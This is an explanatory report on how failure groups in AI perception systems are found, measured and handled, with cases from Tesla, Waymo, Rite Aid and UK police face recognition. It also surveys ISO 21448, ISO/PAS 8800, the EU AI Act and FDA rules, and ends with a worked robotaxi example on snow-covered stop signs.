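| The greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | How much worse FSD sees in each condition |
| The number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Whether such examples were rare in training |
| Counts of correct, false and missed detections of poor visibility | Whether the detection software works |
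| The time between poor visibility coming into view, its detection and the warning | Whether the driver has time to react |
| Miles driven each month, by driving mode and model of car | How much people use FSD |

Detection distances are more useful for a decision than a single accuracy score. At 65 miles per hour, a car that first detects a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead will reach it in about two seconds. If Tesla knew how this distance shrinks as fog thickens, it could set a maximum speed for each level of visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla for any results it has broken down by severity, such as fog density.

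The mileage request does not include a breakdown by weather or visibility. Without one, nobody can calculate FSD's crash rate per mile in fog or compare it with the rate in clear weather.

NHTSA's definition of the group is also partly circular. It covers conditions that the car can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Light fog falls outside it if FSD still classifies objects and the path ahead properly, so the group contains only conditions in which the system fails. The figures for fog, smoke and glare don't have this problem because people can identify these conditions without knowing how FSD performed.

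The agency also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the color of its degraded-FSD warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. It asks Tesla to defend public claims such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this may respond to a warning more slowly, or keep using FSD in weather where it works badly.

The agency also wants to know what Tesla changed to stop cars from braking unnecessarily in poor visibility, and whether these changes made the software miss more real problems. Software that reports poor visibility less readily would cause fewer needless slowdowns, but it could also warn fewer drivers who need to take over.

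### Flooded roads: the car saw the water

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and says nobody was hurt.

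The failure group, flooded lanes on faster roads, is easy to describe, but the recall report leaves the space for the cause blank. The failure is one of the whole system, which has to detect the water, judge whether it is safe to cross and then decide to stop. A test of water detection alone might have found nothing wrong, and collecting more photos of floods might have fixed the wrong part. Vision may still have contributed, since the car detected the water only as "potentially" untraversable and may have misjudged its depth.

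On the same day, before the problem had been diagnosed, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and in places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. It later recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected system. The restriction was an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

Waymo can enforce this restriction without relying on the car's reaction to water. It can use a forecast of heavy rain and a map of low-lying roads to keep cars away from possible floods, but the cars then also avoid many roads that turn out to be dry. A limit on only flooded roads would lose Waymo less business, but it would rely on the car to avoid the water when it got there, which the car had just failed to do.

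### Freeway construction zones: a repair that did not end the problem

Waymo's other recall combined several possible causes under one description. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. According to the report, the system wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

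These causes need different repairs. More training images of cones and signs could help a car that does not recognize a construction zone, but not one that recognizes it and enters anyway to avoid something else. Waymo's software update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The company also gave remote staff more ability to help and changed its operations to better identify planned closures. It paused freeway driving after the May events, resumed it on June 25, and finished updating all 3,871 affected vehicles by June 29.

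Three cars entered the closure on Highway 101 on November 5, after this repair. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's freeway ban took effect on November 11, and Paoletto reports that the DMV found a hazard despite the company's earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

The new incidents show that the repair did not eliminate the failure, but they do not show whether it made the failure less frequent. There were 13 known entries in April and May and three on November 5. To compare the periods, Waymo would need to know how many closures its cars passed in each. If they passed 10,000 closures before the repair and 20,000 after it, the entry rate fell from 1.3 to 0.15 per thousand. If they passed only 1,000 after it, the rate rose to 3 per thousand. Even a large improvement might not satisfy a regulator,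 because people work on foot in these zones.

A ban on all freeways covers more than construction zones, but it is easier to enforce than a narrower rule because a car's map always shows whether it is on a freeway. A car can't stay out of a construction zone it doesn't recognize. Waymo can add planned closures to its maps, but the police may stop or slow traffic without notice, as they did on Highway 280.

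The DMV restricted only Waymo's freeway service. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), Waymo continued to operate on ordinary streets and also chose to restrict freeway driving in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the company was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

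### A good average can coexist with a justified restriction

Waymo's overall safety record was good when California imposed the ban. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that, over about 271 million miles, its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, and that its own cars had about 185.

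A serious problem in construction zones would barely change these figures. Suppose 0.1% of the miles were in freeway construction zones, and Waymo's cars had injury crashes there 20 times as often as human drivers do on average. That would add about 20 crashes to the 185, and the reduction would still be 80%, because so few of the miles were driven in those zones.

Waymo says the three cars that entered the closure on Highway 101 did not hit anything, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. These incidents still matter because a car that drives at speed among road workers can kill someone. A company can therefore be right that its cars are safer than human drivers overall, and a regulator can still be right to keep them off one kind of road.

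The 82% figure comes from Waymo, but its cars also did better than human drivers in an independent study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared crash rates over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

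That average also hides differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The difference may be smaller in San Francisco because Waymo's cars crash more often there or because human drivers crash less often, so the city is not necessarily a failure group for Waymo's vision. To identify a repair, someone would have to compare Waymo's own crash rates in the three cities and then look for a cause, such as hills, fog or dense traffic.

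Some recorded failures don't seem to form a coherent group. The Next Web also mentions an NHTSA investigation of Avride, an Uber partner, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. The agency described the cars' behaviour as "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability". If that diagnosis is right, restricting the cars to certain weather or road types would not contain the problem, and the company would have to improve their driving in general or take them off the road. By contrast, Waymo could look for the fault in one recognizable situation when it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses.

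### Rite Aid: a restriction that applied to every customer

In the best-known US action against face recognition in shops, incidents again came first and there were few measurements. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the program matched a customer's face to a photo in the company's gallery, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The FTC said that thousands of these matches were false, and that in one case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

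The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. It also blamed the way Rite Aid ran the system. Many gallery photos were poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. The company had not tested the program's accuracy before using it and did not monitor how often it was wrong.

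Rite Aid's choice of stores for face recognition also determined who bore the errors. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Even if every store with face recognition had produced the same number of false alerts, those other areas would have had about 60% of the false alerts with only about 20% of the chain's stores. An algorithm with equal error rates would therefore not have made the system fair.

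The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos it had collected and any models built from them. If it later used such a system, it would have to test for inaccuracy and bias, and stop using it if it could not control the risks. The order applied to all customers, not just the groups with more false matches.

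The order applied only to Rite Aid, which had already stopped using the technology in 2020. The company disputed the allegations and described its use as a pilot in a limited number of stores. It closed its last stores in October 2025, before the five years were over, so it is unknown whether the company could have met the conditions for using the technology again.

It was enough for the FTC that the false matches had harmed people and that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The FTC did not need to establish which part of the system caused each one. Bad photos, a lenient threshold, an algorithm that works less well on some groups and the choice of stores could all have contributed, and an engineer repairing the system would want to know which did.

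### Police face searches in the UK

British police had something that Rite Aid lacked, an independent test with results by ethnicity. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the algorithm that police use to compare a photo of a suspect with images in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the results in December 2025. They include the share of searches that returned a wrong candidate when the person was not in the database. At one setting, the figures were:

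| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people combines two very different rates. In 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, about 99 would return someone else, compared with 4 in 1,000 for Black men. As in *Gender Shades*, an audit by race alone would have missed this difference. But the rate for Black men was still about ten times the rate for white people, so the problem was not confined to women.

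The result changed police practice only briefly. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council had responded by raising the similarity score required for a match. This cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the Council reversed the change a month later. Searches continued, with officers checking the possible matches.

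A possible match can be the wrong person, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much the stricter setting harmed investigations. To judge the decision, the police would need to know how many correct identifications they lost and how many false matches they avoided in each group. The stricter setting did little harm to investigations if most of the lost matches were wrong, but if most were correct, the police had to weigh unsolved crimes against the risk to innocent people, especially Black women.

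Checks by officers reduce that risk but may not remove it. An algorithm returns faces that resemble the suspect, so its mistakes are likely to be hard for a person to spot too. If officers rejected 90% of the false matches, one would still remain in about 10 of every 1,000 searches for Black women, compared with 0.04 of every 1,000 for white people. The ratio between the groups would stay the same if officers spotted errors equally well in both.

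The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm and that independent tests had found no statistically significant bias in it. It planned to try the algorithm in early 2026. With the new algorithm, police would not have to choose between more leads and fewer false matches, if it performs as well on the photos they use as it did in the tests.

Live face recognition is a separate system that uses cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In 2023 NPL tested the algorithm used by London's Metropolitan Police and by South Wales Police. NPL found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the stricter settings, but Black people had more false alerts at more lenient settings. The same algorithm can therefore pass or fail a fairness test depending on how an operator sets it.

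In its report on the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned. Eight involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a gap precisely, and interpreting them depends on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of the 10 would involve Black people about one time in 18. If 30% were Black, this would happen less than one time in 600. The make-up of the list of wanted people also matters, as it does in Grother's calculation for searches of a gallery.

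### What such records leave out

The main weakness of the driving records is that they don't show how many miles the cars drove in poor visibility. Nine Tesla crashes would be a high rate over one million miles in such conditions and a low one over 100 million. The rate alone would not be enough, because human drivers also crash more often in fog. The best comparison would be between drivers using FSD and similar drivers without it, on the same kinds of road and in the same visibility.

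Regulators' knowledge also depends on what companies record and disclose. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that Tesla redacted some of the data it gave about its driver-assistance system in a fatal crash. Nothing so far shows that poor visibility was involved, but redactions can prevent outsiders from telling whether a crash belongs to a known failure group. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

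A company can also overlook a failure group because of how it searches its own records. If it searches for crashes in which the car detected poor visibility, it will miss those in which the car failed to detect it, the defect NHTSA suspects in Tesla's system. The company could find those crashes independently of the car's detection by using weather reports and the position of the sun at the time of each crash.

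Failures that few people notice may go unreported. A video of the Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol spread widely online, but a car that drives into an empty closure at night may leave no record outside the company. In face recognition, if staff respond to a false match only by watching the customer more closely, the customer may never learn of it. A shop can count such errors only if its staff record the outcome of every alert, including those that lead to nothing.

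## What standards, laws and development teams require before release

Crash reports and complaints arrive only after people have been exposed to a failure. Several standards and laws require developers to look for failures before release. Some only require developers to measure how a model performs on particular groups, some also require them to tell buyers the results, and a few set a standard that the whole system must meet.

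### ISO 21448: hazards when nothing is broken

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies". These are either gaps in the specification, as when Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, or limits on performance, as when a detector can't make out a stop sign under snow. A triggering condition is the circumstance in which an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour.

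*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out how a driving condition can lead to a hazard. For example, snow covers part of a stop sign and exposes a weakness in the detector. The detector misses the sign, which contributes to the car driving through the intersection without stopping. A company can therefore keep the car away from snowy signs, improve the detector, or change the rest of the car so that it stops even when the detector fails.

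A failure group is not always a triggering condition. The performance gap is a difference between a model's error rates, whereas a triggering condition has to lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. A detector may miss most distant parked cars without putting anyone in danger. Conversely, a condition that makes the model only slightly worse than usual can be a serious hazard at high speed.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives poor weather and poor-quality reflections as examples of triggers, and notes that developers can turn the triggers they identify into test scenarios. It adds that the 2019 version of the standard listed aspects to consider when testing perception but did not specify which tests to run. Slice discovery methods are one way to look for triggers that nobody has thought of.

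### Known or unknown, safe or unsafe

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the stop-sign detector, the four areas might contain:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Signs in clear daylight, which the team has tested | Signs under snow, after the team has confirmed the failure |
| Unknown | Signs in a dust storm, if the detector copes but nobody has checked | Signs under snow, before anyone has noticed the failure |

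According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), identifying a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and mitigating it moves it from unsafe to safe. Finding a failure group identifies a hazard if the model also fails on new images from that group. Repairing the model or restricting its use mitigates the hazard.

A restriction leaves the detector as bad in snow as before, so it makes the scenario safe only if the car stays out of snow. A repair can also make other scenarios less safe, as in the experiments where removing one shortcut made a model rely more on another. The team therefore has to sort the scenarios again for each new version of the model.

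*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim as shrinking the unsafe area while keeping the system reasonably available. A car that never leaves the garage would have no unsafe scenarios, but it would not be available either. This is another reason to describe a failure group no more broadly than necessary, since an overly broad description could keep the system out of use in conditions it handles safely.

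*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, describes the steps a developer follows. The developer first evaluates the risk. If it is too high, the developer identifies the triggering conditions and tests the system in known hazardous scenarios. The developer then tests for unknown ones, adds any it finds to the known list, and estimates how likely the system is to meet others that are still unknown. If the remaining risk is unacceptable after either round of tests, the developer has to change the system.

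### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a cycle that begins with an argument for why the AI component will be safe and a list of safety requirements, then moves to data management and model development. The requirements should draw on, among other things, a definition of the inputs the model must handle and any insufficiencies found during use.

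A development team can turn a failure group into a written requirement. If a company finds that its detector misses snow-covered signs, the company could require the detector to find a stated share of them at a stated distance, and require the training and test data to contain enough examples. This is easier if the group is described in the same terms that define the model's inputs, which is one reason Gannamaneni and colleagues search along dimensions that safety experts choose in advance.

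The company still needs a number for the "stated share", which the standard doesn't supply. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in limited conditions but can ask a person to take over.

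### The EU AI Act and groups of persons

The EU AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many uses of face recognition and many AI medical devices. These duties largely do not apply to cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law.

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance on the specific people or groups it is meant for. The instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. These could include failure groups unrelated to who the person is, such as photos taken in poor light. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for possible biases. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, either overall or for any group.

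None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and migration. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The 2027 date would therefore normally apply to a police face-search system, and the 2028 date to a chest X-ray model.

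To measure a gap between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its test photos, which is sensitive data under EU privacy law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### US rules for medical imaging software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has binding rules for several kinds of imaging software, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. One rule covers triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans. An example would be a model that flags possible collapsed lungs so that a radiologist reads those X-rays sooner.

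The rule requires test data with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance on each one, with a confidence interval. Its examples include patients with other diseases, images acquired in different ways, and groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders", meaning factors that could distort the results. A chest drain fits that last description well, but the rule does not mention drains, so the developer or the FDA's reviewers still have to realise that they matter.

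The rules also require the labelling to describe situations in which the device may fail or perform worse than expected, and to summarise results for relevant subsets of cases. A rule published in June 2026 applies similar requirements to software that takes measurements from images, if the manufacturer plans to modify it after release.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more detailed but not binding. The agency has made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In the draft, the FDA asks developers to plan comparisons by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment, such as the brand of camera, and suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Hospital and equipment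 matter because a model can learn the quirks of one site. If that site also treats more patients of one ethnicity, the effect can look like a performance gap between ethnic groups.

Under the draft, a developer that claims its device works well for a particular group needs enough patients from that group to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, it should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from that group. A developer could avoid the stricter test by making no such claim. The FDA could still respond to a poor result, since the draft says poor performance in a group may affect which patients the device is meant for.

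The draft also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, because patients, scanners and the way doctors use the device can change. But the agency says it generally does not require such a plan for devices that reach the market by showing they are equivalent to an existing one.

### Duties to measure, disclose and meet a threshold

| | Measure | Disclose | Meet a minimum for each group |
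|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Examine data for bias; document accuracy for relevant groups | Performance on groups, when appropriate | No figure |
| FDA's binding rules for imaging software | Enough cases from important cohorts | Results for relevant subsets; situations where the device may fail | No figure |
| FDA's draft guidance | A planned analysis for each relevant group | Performance across important groups | No figure, but poor results may narrow the permitted use |

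Some binding FDA rules set a test for the device as a whole. For software that helps doctors diagnose suspicious lesions, for example, the developer must show that doctors perform better with it than without it. The software could pass that test because doctors do better on average, even if they do worse on a small group of patients. ISO 21448 requires the risk to meet an acceptance criterion, which the developer must choose and justify.

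Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. If a label showed that a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 50% in those without, an emergency department would have good reason not to rely on the model. But a busy hospital might still buy it for its overall score. Customers in a shop that uses face recognition can't choose the algorithm, even if the developer reports its error rates openly.

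A legal minimum for every group would protect people who have no such choice, but it would be hard to test fairly. Suppose a law required a model to detect at least 80% of cases in each of 20 separate groups, and a developer tested 50 patients with the disease in each. A model that truly detects 85% in every group would still score below 80% in at least one about 92% of the time. A regulator could allow for chance by rejecting the model only when a group's whole confidence interval lies below 80%, but this would give small groups little protection because their intervals are wide.

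### How developers judge that a model is ready

For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, such as data scientists and software engineers, from 17 organisations. Each had about an hour to consider a hypothetical model, trained by an intern on photos from the web, that tells blind people which room they are in. The participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused and some example images, and explained how they would decide whether to release it.

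The researchers had built in several problems. The training photos showed stylish rooms in high resolution, but users would take ordinary pictures of their own homes. Every living room in the training data had a television, so the model could have learned to detect televisions instead of living rooms.

The participants had no common standard for when the model was ready. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind, another would compare the model with existing ones, and a third would leave the decision to the business that requested it. Some would accept more errors on one kind of room to get fewer on another. None had a precise way to judge how severe each failure was, so they had no clear basis for such trade-offs.

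Most participants concentrated on errors they could already see. Only two of the most experienced participants worried that ordinary changes in the images, such as poorer light, would harm the model. Six raised the possibility of "unknown unknowns", which in this study meant errors the model makes with high confidence. Only three tested their explanations of errors before acting on them. One of these three would hide everything that was not white to check whether the model recognised kitchens by their white colour. The rest of the participants typically changed the model or data and checked whether the score improved. The seven engineers whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed for their 2025 study also seldom tested their explanations.

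The study is limited evidence about real releases because the brief was deliberately vague and nobody's product was at stake. A real team would have had more time and could have consulted users, and a company in a regulated industry would have had to follow rules like those above. But Balayn and colleagues show that experienced people don't reliably ask about failure groups unless something prompts them to. The participants also used none of the research tools for finding failures, mostly because they didn't know about them.

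### Taking one group through a decision

Suppose a company plans to open a robotaxi service in a snowy city in April. Its method for discovering failure groups returns photos of stop signs in snow. The numbers in this example are invented, but the company would need real ones.

The development team first has to confirm that the failures form a coherent group. Test cars with safety drivers approach 400 stop signs in snow, and staff record how much of each sign is covered before they see the detector's results. Of the 400 signs, 100 are at least a quarter covered, and the detector fails to find 21 of those in time for the car to stop. Its miss rate for these signs is therefore 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%. It finds all of the other 300 in time, so its miss rate on those is probably below 1%.

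So the description "stop signs in snow" was too broad. Staff can check whether snow covering the signs causes the misses by brushing it off some of the missed signs and driving past them again.

The next factors are exposure and severity. The company expects its cars to approach 2 million stop signs a year, of which 10,000 will be covered. At a miss rate of 21%, the detector will miss 2,100 of the covered signs. If it misses 0.05% of the other signs, that adds about 1,000 misses. Covered signs would then account for about two-thirds of the misses, though they make up only 0.5% of the signs. If one missed sign in 500 leads to a collision, covered signs will cause about four collisions a year.

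That estimate may be too low, because signs are most likely to be covered when roads are slippery. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such links between a scenario and a triggering condition if they rely on exposure to argue that a risk is low. If slippery roads double the chance of a collision, the estimate rises to about eight.

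The company can also work backwards to the error rate that ISO/PAS 8800 takes as given. If it will accept at most one collision a year from covered signs, and one miss in 500 leads to a collision, the detector may miss no more than 500 of the 10,000, or 5%.

The company must then determine whether the car can recognise the condition while driving. The detector can't identify signs it has missed, and a weather service can report snowfall but not which signs the wind has covered with snow. But the car could carry a map of the city's stop signs and stop wherever the map shows one. If the map includes 98% of the covered signs, 42 of the 2,100 misses remain.

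| Option | Missed covered signs a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without changes | 2,100 | Four or more collisions |
| Don't drive on days when signs may be covered | Close to 0 | No service on, say, 30 days a year |
| Stop at every sign on the map | 42 | Needless stops where the city has removed a sign |
| Retrain, if this halves the miss rate | 1,050 | A winter of collecting images, and a new round of tests |

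Retraining alone would leave a miss rate of 10.5%, about twice the limit. The map meets the limit easily, but only if the 98% estimate is right. New or temporary signs may be both missing from the map and unusually dangerous. The company doesn't need to delay the whole launch, because the group won't occur until winter. It could launch in April with the map, suspend the service on snowy days in the first winter, and use those days to test the map with safety drivers in the cars.

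If the tests go well, the company can lift the restriction, but it should decide beforehand when to reimpose it. With the map, it expects about four missed signs in the first 1,000 approaches to covered signs. It could suspend driving in snow if there are 10 or more. If its estimate is right, the chance of a suspension is only about 1%. If the true rate is three times as high, the chance is about 80%. Staff would have to count the misses from video, since the car doesn't register them. A collision at a covered sign, a new version of the detector or a move to another city should each prompt a review without waiting for the count.

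The same questions can lead to a different decision for another product. A hospital can't postpone treating collapsed lungs until spring, so until a repaired model passes new tests, radiologists might have to keep reading every X-ray as promptly as before.

### Do named groups give false comfort?

A model may still have undiscovered failure groups after a company has found, named and dealt with 20 of them, so the list may give the company false confidence that the model is safe. A long list might even be a bad sign, because a model with many known failures may also have many unknown ones.

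Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many failure groups have not been found. Suppose one team finds 20 groups and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's groups. If its 15 groups are also a quarter of all groups, there are about 60, and the two teams together have found 30. The true number is probably higher, because some groups are hard for both teams to find. For example, neither team can find a group that doesn't appear in the photos they both use.

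According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, ISO 21448 requires a developer to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing, rather than a list of known hazards, to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. In practice, this means driving in a representative mix of conditions and counting all failures, including those nobody can describe. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million miles, a fleet has to drive about 3 million miles without one.

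The fleet could pass random testing even if its cars were very dangerous at snow-covered signs, because so few of the test miles would include such signs. Random testing limits the total risk, including the risk from groups nobody has named, while tests of named groups can show that a large share of that risk falls on a few places or people.

The false comfort that a search for failure groups can give is a good reason to keep random testing too, but a weak reason not to search. A team without a list of failure groups is not necessarily more cautious. Most of the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study had no such list, and they still gave little thought to failures they couldn't see. To limit the risk, a company can set aside part of its testing budget for randomly chosen drives or patients, and report those results separately from the results for groups it has already repaired.
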